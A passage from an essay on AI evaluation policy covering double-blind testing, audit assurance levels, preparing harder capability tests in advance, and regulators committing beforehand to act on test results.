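Double-blind evaluation could reduce some of these problems by letting evaluators test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The developer doesn't see the questions, and the evaluator doesn't see the model's inner workings. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini this way in 2026.

Such a test can run on an isolated computer that neither side controls alone. The evaluator loads its questions and a scoring program, and the developer loads the model. Each also publishes a digital fingerprint of what it loaded, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The computer runs the test, releases only the result that both sides agreed to share, and erases the rest. Anyone can later use the fingerprints to check that the evaluator hasn't changed the questions and that the developer is selling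 the model it submitted.

Hiding the test questions from the developer and verifying the model's identity mainly make the evaluator's report more accurate. A developer that never sees the questions can't train its model to answer them, so the evaluator can reuse them. A government could also test for knowledge of classified weapons research without telling the developer what it was looking for. Verifying the model's identity helps with the practical problem of checking a model's final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify how well the safeguards worked in the final configuration of GPT-5.5, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

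The result is certain to become public only if the developer agreed before the test to publish it. A developer that can decide afterwards can run several double-blind tests and announce only the best result, and the secrecy makes the others even harder to discover.

A larger weakness is that blindness makes elicitation harder. Suppose a model fails a hacking task because a tool crashed on the first step. An evaluator who can read the transcript will notice, repair the tool and try again. If the computer releases only the score, the evaluator will record a failure and may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Releasing the transcripts would solve this but would reveal more about the model. Even scores reveal something about the test. A single pass or fail answers one yes-or-no question about it, while separate results on 1,000 questions could help a developer work out what they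 covered.

Double-blind tests therefore work better for fixed questions with clear answers than for open-ended attempts to get the most out of a model. They also can't replace embedding, because questioning a model can't show whether its developer reads the alerts from its monitors.

### Grading the depth of an audit

A customer who hears that an outsider has "evaluated" a system can't tell whether someone spent two weeks with a public version or four months with the training records. In their paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

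Assurance levels show readers how much they can rely on a report, though they give the evaluator no new information about the system. In the public-report calculation, a mediocre report could stop deals and a highly accurate one could restore them, so a buyer who doesn't know which kind they have may react wrongly.

Transluce plans to document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. This more detailed disclosure may help other evaluators more than a single number would, since two audits at the same level can have different gaps.

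An assurance level describes how thoroughly a system was audited, so a dangerous system can receive a high one, and buyers may mistake it for a safety rating. Levels can also go out of date, because an audit that gave strong assurance about one model may provide little about a successor whose capabilities exceed what the tests can measure. An assurance level should therefore come with the date and version of the model it applies to, and should lapse when the developer releases a much more capable one.

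The other difficulty is that only a few hundred specialists work on frontier safety evaluation, which is currently too few to audit every developer continuously. Spreading them evenly would give every developer a shallow audit. It would probably be better to require the highest levels of auditing only for the developers whose models are furthest ahead, since outsiders know least about those models.

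### Building tests before anyone needs them

None of these arrangements produces a harder test by itself. After its evaluation of Mythos 5, METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks, ready for immediate use, before tests alone could give an upper limit on a model's capabilities. An evaluator that starts building such tasks only after a model has solved the old ones won't have them ready in time to evaluate that model.

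How far ahead evaluators should aim depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose an evaluator needs six months to build a set of tests and wants it to last another six. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in that year. So when the best systems can do tasks that take a person 40 hours, the evaluator must already be writing tasks that take 400 hours.

Timing four people on each of 50 such tasks would take 80,000 hours, or 40 people working for a year, and the set would be outdated six months after it was finished. Estimating the human times, as METR mostly does, avoids most of this work. Evaluators could also save money by sharing a reserve of hard tests, or by asking developers for difficult tasks that their staff have recently solved. Tasks from developers would resemble real work more closely, but the developer would know the answers.

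Evaluators also need to keep hard tests secret while holding them in reserve. Each time an evaluator runs a task through a developer's ordinary service, the developer could in principle record it and train on it. A double-blind test would hide the tasks from the developer, which would keep the reserve usable for longer.

Someone has to pay for a test even though, if it is ready in time, it will show only that today's models fail it. Vigilant incentives or a public institute's budget could cover the cost, but bounties for alarming discoveries would not. The main danger is that progress takes an unexpected direction and evaluators waste years of expert time on tasks that no longer correspond to any real risk.

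### Deciding in advance what a result will change

An accurate test achieves nothing if everyone would make the same decision whatever the result. The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík has argued that evaluation helps only when someone has committed to act on what it finds.

The developer in the inspection game can save $2 million by cutting corners on safety. A regulator's test detects this half the time, and a blocked release would cost the developer $10 million. Suppose a badly made system does $4 million of expected harm to the public, but blocking it would cost the public $6 million in lost benefits. When the finished system fails its test, the public is better off if the regulator allows the release anyway. The developer can predict this, so it cuts corners, and the public bears the $4 million of expected harm.

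The same test would change from useless to effective, with no change in accuracy, if the regulator had committed beforehand to block any system that failed. Cutting corners would then cost the developer $5 million on average and save it only $2 million, so the developer would do the safety work and the regulator would never have to block anything.

The promise can still work when the test makes errors, but errors make it more expensive. If the test wrongly fails one safe system in ten, being careful costs the developer $3 million on average (the $2 million of safety work plus a 10% chance of losing $10 million). Cutting corners costs $5 million, so the developer still prefers to be careful. The public loses $600,000 per release to false alarms, far less than the $4 million it would lose without the promise. If the test wrongly failed more than 30% of safe systems, the developer would no longer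 have a reason to be careful.

Commitments of this kind are mostly missing from AI evaluation. Transformer points out that companies have no obligation to follow the advice of the government institutes that test their models. The embedded evaluators can publish, and Transluce can also complain to a board committee, but none of their announced terms lets them stop a release. Publication may be enough when customers or investors are watching closely, but it has less effect when the evaluator can't name the model.

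A promise must also cover unclear test results, which become more common after a jump. METR couldn't put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities and could say only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. A rule that applies "if the model crosses the threshold" doesn't settle whether precautions apply in either case. A better rule would state how likely a crossing must be before precautions apply and who estimates that likelihood.

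The choice of default also affects who will pay for harder tests. Suppose the old tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability in a system that will be on sale for 18 months. Extra precautions would cost the developer $5 million a month. A harder test would cost $10 million, take six months to build, and have a 60% chance of showing that the capability is absent.

| What happens while nobody knows | Developer's average gain from paying for the harder test |
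|---|---|
| Extra precautions apply | $26 million |
| The system is sold without them | −$34 million |

Under the strict default, the test has a 60% chance of saving the developer a year of precautions, worth $60 million, while under the lenient default it has a 40% chance of imposing them. A developer that benefits from doubt has little reason to resolve it quickly, so the strict default makes expertise adjust faster after a jump, and it also protects the public in the meantime.

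However, the strict default can restrict harmless models for months. METR's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable from 8 May until 20 November. A rule that treated every such measurement as a sign of danger would have imposed precautions on all the strongest models for more than six months, including models that turned out to be harmless. Matching the precautions to the particular doubt would reduce unnecessary restrictions. For example, if nobody can rule out advanced hacking skills, a developer could release the model to vetted customers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and keep the rest of its products on general sale.

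Developers may also abandon their own rules once the rules hurt their business, especially if a competitor is about to overtake them. Government rules are harder for developers to rewrite, but the ban on Fable 5 shows that governments can act without a published rule. If officials had said in advance which test results would lead to a suspension and which would end it, Anthropic and its customers could have checked whether the evidence met that standard.
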